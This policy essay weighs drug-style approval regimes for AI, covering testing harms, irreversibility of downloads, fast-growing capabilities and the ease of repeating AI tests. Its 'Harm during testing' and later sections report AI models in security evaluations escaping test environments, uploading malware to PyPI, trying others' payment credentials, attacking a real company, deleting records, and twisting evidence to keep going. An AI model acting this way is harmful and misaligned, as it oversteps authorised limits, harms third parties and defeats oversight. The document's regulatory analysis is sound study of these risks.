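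This weakens the statistical side of drug approval, but drug law also relies on doctors and pharmacists to control who gets many dangerous products. Carpenter and Ezell stress how much the FDA depends on these professions. An AI developer could verify users before giving them access to a model's most dangerous abilities. The regulator would then have to judge those checks as well as the model. Nobody can check users this way if they run a downloaded copy of the model.

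### Harm during testing

An unreleased AI model can cause harm if somebody steals it or if it gets out of its test environment, whereas a drug that never reaches the market usually does no harm.

In four incidents, a configuration error let Claude models break into real systems during security tests that Anthropic runs before release. The models had to find secret information on a fictional target. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it puts on released models, which is standard in such tests. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

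Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most software in the Python programming language is installed. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to pay for a phone number with other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the malicious software, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

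Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company but attacked it anyway because the company had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data and deleted records.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

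Drugs are normally controlled more closely in trials than after approval, but these models were less restricted in testing than customers' models would have been. Anthropic later found that the security filters on its released Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A law that required more testing without safeguards could therefore increase the danger unless it also required secure test environments.

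Because of this, any rule that applies only when a developer is ready to release a model would fail. Part of the comparison with drugs still holds, because drug law also requires permission before the first human trial. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether an AI developer should need approval before a large training run, some kinds of further training, or even the operation of a large data centre. A regulator deciding before training would have no finished model to examine, so it would have to judge the developer's precautions and results from earlier models.

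### No way to recall a download

In 1937 FDA inspectors could track down almost every bottle of Elixir Sulfanilamide. But someone who has downloaded an AI model can copy it for almost nothing, remove its safeguards and keep it indefinitely.

For downloadable models, this defeats any arrangement that lets a company sell first and finish the safety evidence later.

Persistent pesticides are a closer precedent for AI than drugs are. They are hard to remove once they have spread through soil and water, and EU law bars the most persistent and accumulating ones without exception.

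The comparison is imperfect because a downloaded model does nothing until somebody runs it, and some of the danger fades. A model that can exploit a software flaw becomes less useful to attackers once companies fix the flaw. Instructions for growing a virus would stay useful for much longer.

### Abilities that double in months

METR measures AI progress by *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's mostly software-based tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows about sevenfold during a ten-month drug review and about a hundredfold during a two-year rat study.

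In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that different treatments of the human completion times changed the time horizon's doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those completion times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A regulator could therefore rely more on the trend than on a fixed time horizon limit such as 20 hours.

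Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, so progress may be slower in other areas. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A single timetable for testing every ability would probably be too slow for some and needlessly fast for others.

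Tests of AI models go out of date during a slow review, although the delay doesn't make the results for a particular model wrong if the developer leaves it unchanged. In January 2026, when the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the figure would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the prediction already looked much too low, because a newer model had reached about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Most of the tasks behind METR's original measurements took people eight hours or less, so few were hard enough to test the strongest models (METR, 2026).

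Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when tests fall behind. They put all dangers on a single scale and let $r(u)$ be how sensitive the available tests are at level $u$. If a model's true level $y_t$ has passed a danger threshold $y^*$, the chance that the tests fail to show it is

$$\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

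Suppose the scale counts doublings of ability and $r=1$ at every level. The tests then miss a model one doubling past the threshold 37% of the time, and a model two doublings past it 14% of the time. But if the hardest test is only half a doubling above the threshold, the chance of a miss never falls below 61%, however capable the model becomes. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend investing in tests for more severe dangers as well as tests close to what current models can do.

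The pace of AI changes how regulators could apply burden-of-proof rules from drugs and chemicals. A regulator would need to review models in weeks and have harder tests ready before they are needed, whereas toxicologists have been able to use much the same animal studies for decades.

### Where AI is easier to test

AI is easier to test in some ways. Testing whether a drug or chemical causes cancer takes hundreds of rats and about two years. Testers can run thousands of copies of an AI model at once, without harming any animals or patients. Where they would need 3,000 patients to study a drug's side effect, they may need only 3,000 automated runs to get comparable evidence about a model.

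Testers can also return a model to an exact point in an earlier run and change one detail, as Anthropic did with the 2026 incidents. Mythos 5 still attacked the systems when Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that they were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

An unreleased research model had looked more reassuring because it stopped its attack as soon as it detected that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack, so the original good behaviour may have been luck. Doctors can't check a patient's recovery in this way, because they can't return the patient to an earlier state.

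Developers can repeat part of a model's training. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through training and gave it more of the exercises about respecting limits. It then scored the retrained copy and the finished Mythos 5 from 1 (best) to 10 on how far they twisted evidence to justify continuing a task. The retrained copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished model.

AI tests can be repeated at low cost, which would help a regulator check a developer's honesty. The FDA had to compare Industrial Bio-Test's reports with the laboratory's records to catch it, because repeating thousands of animal studies would have been impractical. An AI regulator with access to the model could rerun a sample of the developer's tests. This makes the case for borrowing from laboratory regulation stronger for AI than for chemicals.

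Some AI tests still take a lot of human labor, though. Uplift trials need human participants, and comparing a model with experts means recruiting experts. If two skilled people try each of 50 new tasks, and each attempt takes 40 hours, the comparison takes 4,000 hours of skilled work.

Repeating a test also doesn't help if it leaves out the conditions that matter. Anthropic's audits before release did not predict such serious misbehaviour. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real.

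Anthropic has since built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower figure means for real systems. A regulator could not resolve that doubt by running the same simulation more times.

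### The FDA did not start with these conditions either

Carpenter and Ezell reject the idea that these differences mean approval must wait until AI testing improves. They say that nothing in their analysis should be read as "an impossibility result".

The FDA gained its powers over new drugs through laws passed in 1938 and 1962, and some of the features that now make approval possible came from those laws. For example, companies had to report their trials, and they set up departments to deal with regulators.

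Drug regulators got some of their tools from research that developed alongside regulation. Pharmacologists and statisticians were improving trials for their own reasons, and cancer researchers strongly influenced the FDA's approach to phased trials. AI regulation would also depend on research, and a law can fund that research but can't guarantee that it will succeed.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments could learn from lighter rules first, such as duties to report tests and incidents. But they acknowledge that drug regulation developed over most of a century, often in response to disasters, and that the worst AI disasters might be hard to recover from. A government can't plan to learn from an AI accident that kills millions the way the US learned from the elixir deaths, which led to a better drug law within a year.

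Carpenter and Ezell considered the two greatest obstacles to be enforcement and the measurement of rare and severe harms. Enforcement now looks more manageable, at least for models on American companies' servers, because the June export controls on Anthropic showed that the government can get a model withdrawn. Measurement remains much harder.
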